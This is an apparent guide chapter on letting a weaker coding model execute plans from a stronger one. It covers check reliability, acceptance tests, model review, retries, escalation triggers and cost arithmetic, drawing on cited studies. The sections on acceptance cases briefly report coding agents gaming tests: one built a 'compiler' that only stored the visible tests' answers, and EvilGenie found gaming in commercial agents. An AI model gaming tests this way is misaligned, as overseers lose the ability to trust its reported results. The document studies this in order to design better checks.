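If *s* = 0.6, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, then out of 100 pieces of work, 60 are right, and 57 of those pass. The other 40 are wrong, and 8 of those pass. So 57 of the 65 accepted pieces are right, or 88 per cent. With *b* = 0.05, two wrong pieces pass and the share rises to 97 per cent. Raising *a* to 1 would barely change this share, because *a* mainly determines how much good work the company rejects and pays for again.

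A weaker executor needs a stricter check. If only 30 per cent of its work is right, 67 per cent of the work that passes the original check will be right. To bring that back to 88 per cent, the check could pass only about 6 per cent of wrong work. If a check passes right and wrong work equally often, accepted work is no more reliable than unchecked work.

### Six checks on the job queue

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most effort. For an executor adding retries to the job queue, it gives one mistake that each check would probably catch and one that it would probably miss.

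| Check | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | A call to `fail_job` in a file that doesn't import it | A count of attempts kept in the worker's memory |
| Existing tests | Successful jobs that no longer leave the queue | A job that runs four times |
| Planner's acceptance cases | A job that runs four times, or a count lost in a restart | A miscount when a job first fails and then kills its worker |
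| Executor's own tests | A misspelt status | "A limit of three" misread as three retries |
| Review by another model | A second copy of the rules in `fail_job` | A payment job wrongly marked as repeatable in the database |
| Review by a person who knows the business | The wrongly marked payment job | A rare clash between two workers that take the same job |

### Compilers and existing tests

A type checker can report the missing import before the program runs. Such tools need so little computation that they can run after every edit, as can the conflict detector that Chacón Sartori tested. But they don't check how many times a job may run, so code can pass their checks and still break the company's rules.

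Existing tests protect behaviour that already works. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents working on a later request made the code fail a test it had previously passed. This happened in 23 to 43 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. The agents couldn't see these tests. In a separate comparison, the developers' earlier tests were left in the project, and two models' success rates on the next request were 4 to 5 percentage points higher. The tests may have helped partly by revealing names and conventions that the next request assumed.

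Existing tests can also fail when the work is correct. The job queue may have an old test that checks that a job's status is "failed" after one failure. Correct retry code breaks that test, and an executor told to keep every test passing might remove the retries. So the brief should name any tests that the change makes obsolete.

A repair can also pass the tests and still be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8 per cent of passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, and another in which 12.75 per cent of an older agent's repairs were wrong but passed. One reason, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), is that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix, so it can miss a repair that breaks something the other test files cover. A company can avoid this particular error by running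 its whole test suite.

### Why the planner should write the acceptance cases first

A model's own code influences the tests it writes for that code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python problems, then had each model write tests for its own faulty code. Tests written in a new session, from the task description alone, detected about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the code in the same conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not remove the disadvantage.

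Neither the number of tests nor how much of the code they ran explained the difference. Tests that models wrote with the code in view often produced the faulty result but failed to flag it properly, which suggests that the models based the expected result on the code. Stating the expected result also seems to be the hardest part of writing a test. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on seven benchmarks. On each one, about 80 per cent or more of the errors were in the expected result and the rest were in the input. The most valuable part of the planner's first case is therefore the statement that the job runs three times and ends as "failed".

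In this experiment, the same model wrote both the code and the tests, so the results support writing test cases before the code exists but don't show how much it helps to have a stronger model write them. A planner that has read the user's request should share fewer of the executor's misunderstandings, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not test this.

Even 25 per cent is a low detection rate. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that model-written tests detected at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the models had a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

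A planner can check how strict its test cases are by running them on code it knows is wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens benchmark tests this way. It generates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. For the job queue, the planner could take the executor's finished code, change the limit to four or move the count into memory, and see whether any case fails.

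### What acceptance cases cannot catch

If the company meant three retries and the planner wrote three runs in total, the plan, the cases and the code will contain the same mistake, and every case will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same misunderstanding go wrong on the same inputs. Rerunning the cases or adding more from the same plan won't reveal the misunderstanding. The planner can reduce the risk by showing the cases to the user before the work starts, since the user can read four concrete examples in a minute without knowing the code.

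An executor can also pass the test cases it has seen without building what they describe. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests covered each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

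The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the harness searched for solutions. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. In the worst runs on programs of over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

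An agent can produce this gap without gaming the measure, by trying and failing to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose), is therefore too broad. But *EvilGenie* (2025) found outright gaming in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on problems with unambiguous instructions.

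A planner can guard against both problems by withholding some test cases from the executor, especially ones that combine behaviours. For example, one test could have a job fail once, its next worker die, and the queue then restart. The job should run exactly once more. This follows from the rules the executor already has, so a correct solution should pass even though the executor hasn't seen the test.

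### Tests written by the executor

An executor that misreads its instructions will usually write the same misreading into its tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that, in most of its failed runs, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* reports that agents' work on the build tool make passed all of their tests, but the program could build little beyond a simple C program. Using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages exposed many missing features, which took about another week to add and debug.

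A model's own tests can also fail correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a specification, then ran the tests on the developers' correct code. The code passed the whole set only 30 to 56 per cent of the time. This can happen because the model misread the specification or because the specification is silent or misleading, and the categories in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) cover both causes. GPT-5.6-Sol's tests passed 30 per cent of correct implementations and about 49 per cent of wrong ones. On those figures, the tests would be worse than no check, although the second figure comes from only ten projects.

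These tests may still help the executor while it works, but the benefit is hard to detect. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the instructions for four models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files by default. When told to, it wrote them for almost every task but solved 359 of 500, the same number as before. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks but used 49 per cent fewer input tokens, and DeepSeek v3.2 solved 9 fewer with 33 per cent fewer tokens.

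None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a loss of about six points. The agents could also run existing tests and short checks from the command line, which may be why the effect was smaller than when Liu and colleagues removed the whole reproduction phase from the plan. Chen and colleagues also found that the test files contained several times as many statements that print a value as statements that check one. The agents seem to have used the test files largely to see what the program was doing, which helps with debugging but gives the planner little basis for deciding whether to accept the result.

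### How well do models review code?

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review finished implementations, half of them right and half wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write tests. The table shows four of the reviewers, and its last column applies the formula above to an executor that is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted (%) | Right work rejected (%) | Accepted work that is right (%) |
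|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54.9 | 41.5 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 61 |

Even the best reviewer would raise the reliability of accepted work by only four points. The Claude models accepted almost everything, while the OpenAI models rejected a lot of correct work as well as incorrect work.

Models review some other code much more accurately. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests how well models review hardware designs, the best models judged about 97 per cent of single modules correctly, and one of them was the small Claude Haiku 5.5. On a harder set, average accuracy fell from 86 to 67 per cent. Models probably did worse in Cuadron and Gupta's study largely because the mistakes were harder to find. The wrong implementations there came from capable agents that had already tested their work and considered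 it finished, so few obvious mistakes remained. A planner that reviews an executor's work after the tests pass is in a similar position.

The main problem with most of the hardware reviewers was that they rejected correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same problem on short programs, and more elaborate review prompts made it worse. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. The reviewer of the dead-worker piece should therefore receive the brief and its cases along with the code.

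### Does a stronger reviewer catch more?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger and a weaker model review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it returned a final program instead of a verdict.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved (%) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6 | 0.19 |
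| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8 | 0.38 |

Working alone, GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems. When Opus, the stronger model, reviewed its programs, Opus fixed 26 of these failures and broke 5 programs that had been correct. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 and broke 6. Opus did slightly better, but the net difference of six problems could be due to chance. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, so a weaker model should not be allowed to rewrite a stronger model's work.

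Opus alone also solved about as many problems as the pair with Opus as reviewer, and cost half as much. On problems this short, checking a program carefully takes about as much work as writing one. Review by the stronger model is more cost-effective when the executor has done a lot of searching and testing that the reviewer doesn't have to repeat.

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two checks that each pass 20 per cent of wrong work will together pass only 4 per cent if they err independently, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not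 do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus.

Cuadron and Gupta's results give a clearer reason not to let the executor's model review its own work. The three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models'. Using different kinds of reviewer, as Cursor did, is a sensible way to reduce shared blind spots, but different models can still make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

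### What a person adds

Human reviewers apply standards that tests don't measure. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them at the time. After adjusting for this acceptance rate, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

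Some refusals were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Getting AI work accepted is probably easier than the study suggests, because the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The result suggests putting the project's conventions in the brief, since a weaker model is unlikely to infer all of them and no acceptance case will test them.

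The 68 per cent figure also shows that maintainers reject a good deal of acceptable work, or at least disagree about what is acceptable. A person's time is best spent on questions that the other checks can't answer, such as whether the database marks the right jobs as safe to repeat.

### Do more attempts help?

If a check rejects the work, the executor can try again. With the original figures, each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, so three independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one that is accepted (1 − 0.35³). Accepted work is still right only 88 per cent of the time, because each attempt faces the same check. Out of 100 tasks, allowing three attempts raises the number that end with correct work from 57 to 84, and the number that end with accepted but wrong work from 8 to 12.

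Attempts by one model are not independent, however, because they share the same training and any ambiguity in the brief. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models completed 51 per cent of chains on an average attempt, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 71 per cent of chains. If every attempt had an independent 51 per cent chance of success, the second figure would be nearly 100 per cent.

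Failures that look different can also have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a problem with 34 partly correct solutions that failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Most of them shared the underlying mistake of relying on a general rule of thumb instead of working out the structure of the input.

This makes retries less useful than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose the executor is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 30 per cent on the other half. Its average is still 60 per cent, and the check still accepts 65 per cent of first attempts. But after up to three attempts, the check has accepted work on only 90 per cent of tasks, and just 84 per cent of that work is right. Most of the retries are on hard tasks, where each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check.

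Telling the executor what failed works better than only rejecting its work. Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3 that verification had failed, without giving details. The share of mistakes repaired rose from about 30 per cent after one message to between 54 and 59 per cent after eight. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three without details. The planner should therefore usually name the failed case. If that case had been kept back from the executor, the planner then needs a new one, because the executor can now write code to fit that particular example.

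## When should the stronger model step back in, and when does delegation save money?

If an executor still fails after a retry or two, further attempts may only repeat the mistake. Bringing back the stronger model costs more but makes success more likely. Whether delegation saves money depends on how often the executor needs this help, how much it needs each time, and how many failures nobody notices.

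### What should trigger escalation?

The simplest trigger for bringing the stronger model back is a failed check. If the executor's retry code lets a job run four times, the planner's acceptance case fails and the harness can send the work back to the planner. This is only as reliable as the check, which can miss errors or fail correct code.

A repeated error suggests that the executor is missing an idea and hasn't just slipped. The brief for the dead-worker piece included this trigger.

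A limit on turns, tokens or minutes stops a run that isn't making progress, even if nobody knows why it is stuck. But a tight limit also stops runs that would have succeeded, as in Smékal's first attempt.

Finally, the executor can ask for help, but a harness shouldn't rely on this alone, because most of the models Pu and colleagues tested rarely did so on software tasks.

The stronger model can then give advice, write a new plan or take over. Advice might be one sentence, such as "raise the count when a worker takes the job", and the executor then continues. A new plan changes the whole approach, so the stronger model has to read more before writing it. A takeover costs about as much as giving the stronger model the task from the start.

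### Planning only after a failed attempt

*PaT*, by Yoon, Lee and colleagues, evaluates a method called Planning-after-Trial. A small model writes several candidate programs, and the system generates about seven tests per problem. If a candidate passes every test, the system returns it. Otherwise, a larger model splits the problem into smaller functions, the small model attempts each in the same way, and the system tests the combined program. The system stops when another round passes no more tests than the previous one.

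An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 87.4 per cent of short Python problems when a 32-billion-parameter model did the planning. The larger model solved 88.4 per cent when it did both the planning and the coding, but the pair cost only 31 per cent as much. However, having the larger model do both jobs costs five times as much as having it simply answer once. The table shows the costs recalculated relative to that single answer.

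| Writes the code | Plans after a failure | Solve rate (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, one answer | – | 83.4 | 1.0 |
| 4B | 4B | 83.1 | 0.7 |
| 4B | 32B | 84.8 | 0.9 |
| 8B | 8B | 85.6 | 1.3 |
| 8B | 32B | 87.4 | 1.6 |
| 32B | 32B | 88.4 | 5.1 |

The 8B pair solved four percentage points more than a single answer from the larger model and cost about 60 per cent more. Most of the 8B model's improvement came without the larger model's help. It solved 77.6 per cent with one answer, 85.6 per cent with several attempts, tests and its own plans, and 87.4 per cent with the larger model's plans instead of its own.

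Trying first is less attractive when the first attempt usually fails. On harder competition problems, the 4B model solved 34 per cent by trying first and 29 per cent with FunCoder, which considers a plan for every problem before writing code. But trying first cost 38 per cent more than FunCoder. For the 8B model, which failed less often, trying first was 19 per cent cheaper. The 4B model split up 71 per cent of the problems in the hardest group and solved none.

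The generated tests also caused unnecessary planning, because a correct program fails a wrong test and the system then calls the planner. On the HumanEval benchmark, 30 to 44 per cent of problems had at least one wrong test, depending on the model.

### A plan before a takeover

*Collaborative LLM Inference via Planning for Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes COPE, a method that tries cheaper help from a large model before more expensive help. A small model first plans and solves the problem itself, in up to eight different ways. If that fails, the large model writes a short plan and the small model tries again. If that fails too, the large model solves the problem. For programming, a round fails if no attempt passes the tests supplied with the problem. A separate set of hidden tests determines the final score.

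The programming experiment used EXAONE 3.5, with 2.4 billion parameters, as the small model and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the large one. The table shows results on 500 short Python problems.

| Method | Solve rate (%) | Cost of GPT-4o per million problems ($) |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE alone, several attempts | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-4o alone, one attempt | 64.0 | 4,889 |
| EXAONE, then GPT-4o takes over | 64.6 | 2,706 |
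| COPE | 66.4 | 1,279 |

Trying the planning round first seems to have cost half as much as going straight to a takeover, though the two methods also used different prompts. The real saving is smaller because Lee and colleagues count the small model as free. COPE's higher score is weak evidence that the pair is more capable than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had only one attempt and couldn't use the tests.

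In an experiment on maths problems with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the large model, takeovers added little for their cost. Removing the third round cut the cost by about three-quarters and lowered the solve rate only from 74.4 to 71.8 per cent.

Maths problems have no tests to run, so COPE escalated them when the small model's attempts disagreed. But when the attempts agreed, the answer was wrong 16 per cent of the time, and this rule did not catch those errors.

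When the stronger model takes over, it should probably not start from the weaker model's plan. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8 per cent of the maths problems with no plan, but 70.6 and 69.6 per cent with plans from two much smaller models, though either drop could be due to chance. COPE avoids the risk by giving the large model only its own plan in the last round.

### Correcting a run before it fails

On a long task, the executor has used most of its budget by the time a final check fails. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested a system called LivePlan that intervenes during the run. An ordinary program, without a model, detects signs of trouble. It blocks serious mistakes, such as editing before finding the bug or submitting an untested patch. For milder signs, such as staying in one phase for more than seven steps, it adds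 advice and lets the agent continue.

The advice is either a fixed message or a suggestion from a stronger model that reads the steps since the last intervention. The stronger model suggests only what to do next, and the system waits at least five steps before calling it again.

The table shows solve rates on the roughly 264 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two executors, and MiniMax M3 advised the third. The last column shows results for a method called SAGE, in which the stronger model read a complete first run and wrote a new plan for a second run.

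| Executor | No help (%) | Fixed messages only (%) | Advice every five steps (%) | LivePlan (%) | New plan, second run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 50.4 |

Fixed messages alone, without any stronger model, produced between a quarter and two-fifths of LivePlan's gain. LivePlan's lead over regular advice is only two to five points, which could be chance for any one executor. LivePlan also called the stronger model in 83 to 94 per cent of runs, so its rules did little to separate runs that needed help from those that didn't. The rules did reduce interventions from 3–7 per run to 1–3.

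New plans did surprisingly badly. With DeepSeek-V3, they fixed 19 tasks that had failed but broke 26 that had succeeded, while LivePlan fixed 33 and broke 2. In one case, the plan called for editing a file that didn't exist. The executor, which had solved the task without the plan, spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch. But SAGE replanned every task without knowing whether the first run had succeeded. A company with a reliable way to check results would replan only the failures and so avoid most of these losses.

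There is some reason to be cautious about the scores. DeepSeek-V3 solved about 57 of these tasks without help, but in the group's earlier study, which used the same harness, four models including DeepSeek-V3 solved only 31 of the Python tasks between them. Something in the set-up evidently changed, and it affected the scores at least as much as the advice did.

The advice itself cost one to six cents per task. The total cost rose from 5 to 15 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and from 78 cents to $1.04 with Gemini, and stayed at 24 cents with MiniMax. The experiment shows that advice can help a weaker executor. It doesn't show that the pair is cheaper than the stronger model, because Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the advisers would solve alone or what that would cost.

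### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial tool that lets its mid-priced Sonnet or cheap Haiku model consult Opus during a task. Opus reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or an instruction to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens. Opus can't use tools when advising, and the developer can limit the number of calls to it.

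In Anthropic's test on 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with Opus 4.6 as adviser and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. According to a footnote, Sonnet used its thinking mode when it worked alone but not when it had an adviser, which may help explain why adding an expensive model lowered the cost. The advised runs also had a special prompt for coding, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the advice.

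Anthropic later tested a stronger adviser, Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 with this adviser reached about 92 per cent of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro at 63 per cent of the cost, with roughly one call for advice per task. The test covered 482 tasks, according to the podcast SuperDataScience.

A relative score of 92 per cent means the pair solves fewer tasks than Fable 5 alone. If Fable 5 solves 90 tasks out of 100, the pair solves about 83, and someone has to deal with the other seven. How much the advice contributed depends on Sonnet 5's own score. SuperDataScience reports that Sonnet 5 alone passed over 75 per cent of the tasks, at 75 cents each. On that figure, the advice helped only if Fable 5 alone solves more than about 82 per cent, because 92 per cent of a lower score would be no better than Sonnet 5's own.

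Google says that in Antigravity's orchestrator, Gemini 4 Carbon as the planner and Hydrogen together come close to Carbon's success rate while using 24 per cent less quota and finishing 19 per cent faster. Diario TI's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* points out that nobody has independently verified this. Diario TI and Xataka name the benchmark as Terminal-Bench 4.1, while Kumari (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, names version 4.0. None of them gives Carbon's score or the pair's, so the gap could be one point or ten. Quota is also a subscriber's usage allowance, so Google's own costs may not fall by the same proportion.

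### The break-even point

Suppose that planning, execution and checking cost *D* in total, and that the stronger model would charge *C* to do the whole task alone. The executor succeeds with probability *q*. If the check detects every failure and the stronger model then redoes the task, the company always pays *D* and pays *C* as well in a share 1 − *q* of cases:

expected cost = D + (1 − q)C

This is less than *C* only if

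D < qC, or q > D ÷ C

If a delegated attempt (*D*) costs $0.80 and the stronger model (*C*) costs $2.00, the executor must succeed more than 40 per cent of the time for delegation to save money. At a 60 per cent success rate, the expected cost is $0.80 + 0.4 × $2.00 = $1.60. Delegation then saves 20 per cent, even though the delegated attempt costs 60 per cent less than the stronger model.

In Anthropic's result, the pair cost 63 per cent as much as using Fable 5 throughout. If Fable 5 solves 90 per cent of tasks, the pair fails on about 17 per cent. By the formula, having Fable 5 redo all of those would raise the cost to about 80 per cent, reducing the saving from 37 to about 20 per cent.

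The formula underestimates the cost of delegating if the tasks the executor fails are also harder for the stronger model, as they probably are. Suppose the stronger model still costs $2.00 per task on average, but $3.00 on the 40 per cent of tasks the executor fails. The expected cost of delegating is then $0.80 + 0.4 × $3.00 = $2.00 per task, so it saves nothing.

Giving the executor advice and a second attempt before a takeover can reduce the expected cost. This saves money on average if *A*, the cost of the advice and the second attempt, is less than *rC*, where *r* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In the original example, if *A* is 50 cents and *r* is 40 per cent, the expected cost falls from $1.60 to $1.48.

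Similar arithmetic shows when to try a task before planning it. Suppose planning accounts for half of the 80 cents. An unplanned attempt then costs 40 cents, and if it fails, a planned attempt costs another 80. Trying first is cheaper than always planning only if the unplanned attempt succeeds more than half the time. This fits Yoon and colleagues' results, where trying first cost more with the smallest model on hard problems.

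### Failures that nobody detects

An imperfect check can make delegation look cheaper than it is. The check from the previous section passes 95 per cent of correct work and 20 per cent of wrong work. If the executor is right 60 per cent of the time, the check rejects 35 of every 100 pieces. The expected cost is then $0.80 + 0.35 × $2.00 = $1.50 per task, ten cents less than with a perfect check, but the company accepts wrong code in eight of every 100 tasks.

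If each of these mistakes later costs *L* to fix, the average cost per task is $1.50 + 0.08*L*. This reaches $2.00, the cost of the stronger model, when *L* is $6.25, or about six minutes' work for an engineer who costs $60 an hour. Most faults in running software take longer than that to find and repair, and one that charges customers twice would cost far more.

The stronger model also makes mistakes that the check misses, so only the additional missed mistakes count against delegation. A company can estimate how many there are by having people review samples of accepted work produced with and without delegation.

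### Tests in which mixing models did not pay

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, on a developer's blog, advises against mixing models, based on tests from April 2026. The tests involved building a new chat application with the web framework Ruby on Rails, and each result was scored out of 100. In the first round, six set-ups gave a strong model a cheaper subagent and instructions that encouraged delegation, but the strong model did all the work itself every time. AkitaOnRails then forbade it to write code, and later had Claude Opus 4.7 direct a cheaper model in a separate program. The table shows some of the results.

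| Set-up | Score | Minutes | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | 97 | 18 | 4.04 |
| Opus with Kimi K2.6, separate programs | 97 | 30–40 | 5–7 |
| Opus with Kimi K2.6, one program | 95 | 25 | 3–4 |
| Opus with GLM 5.1 | 93 | 13 | 0.50 plus a subscription |
| Opus with Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 19 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 with itself at lower effort | 94 | 30 | 1–3 |

No pair scored higher than Opus alone. The evidence on cost is less clear than the blog's conclusion suggests. Several pairs were cheaper, and the GPT-5.4 pair cost far less than GPT-5.4 alone, which cost about $16. But the cost figure for GLM probably omits Opus's planning, which cost $2 to $3 in a similar run with Kimi. The blog also gives two prices for the same solo run of Opus, $4.04 and $1.10. At the lower price, almost every pair would be more expensive than Opus alone.

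Each set-up was also run only about once. In AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks Part 2* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked alone on the same task three times. One of the resulting applications worked, and the other two broke on the second chat message. A difference of two to seven points between single runs therefore means little.

Supervising the executor can cost more than running it. In the two successful runs with separate programs, the executors together cost $1.11. AkitaOnRails estimates that Opus cost about $11, because it spent three to five turns on each piece, reading the last result, writing the next brief and checking the files. Planning also cost more than execution in Cursor's cheapest run. A company that counts only the executor's charges and one initial plan will set *D* much too low.

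It can also overestimate *q*. In several of the runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to have finished its work, but its calls had failed because of an incompatibility. The harness had passed the work to Opus without reporting this, and Opus had written all the code. A harness should record which model wrote each change so that takeovers don't count as successes for the executor.

AkitaOnRails acknowledges that a small new application is an unfavourable case for delegation, because its parts depend closely on one another and a strong model can finish it quickly. Applying one refactoring to 50 separate files might give the opposite result, since a single plan would serve all of them. Gu and Lin found that delegation saved least on short tasks. For someone on a flat monthly subscription, using fewer tokens saves nothing until they reach the usage limit.

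### Delay and review time

Escalation also takes time, and the break-even formula can be used to calculate it. Suppose the stronger model needs 25 minutes alone, and a delegated attempt takes 20. If 60 per cent of attempts succeed, the average wait is 20 + 0.4 × 25 = 30 minutes, so delegation is slower. The user waits 45 minutes for every task that fails the first time. Advice during a run adds much less, between 6 and 40 seconds per task in LivePlan. Starting both models at once would avoid the extra wait, but the company would then pay for the stronger model on most tasks.

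The cost of extra human review can easily exceed the savings. In the first example, delegation saved 40 cents per task, which pays for 24 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. If the engineer needs half a minute longer to review the weaker model's code than the stronger model's, delegation loses money. On a long task that costs $50 with the stronger model, the same 20 per cent saving would pay for ten extra minutes of review.
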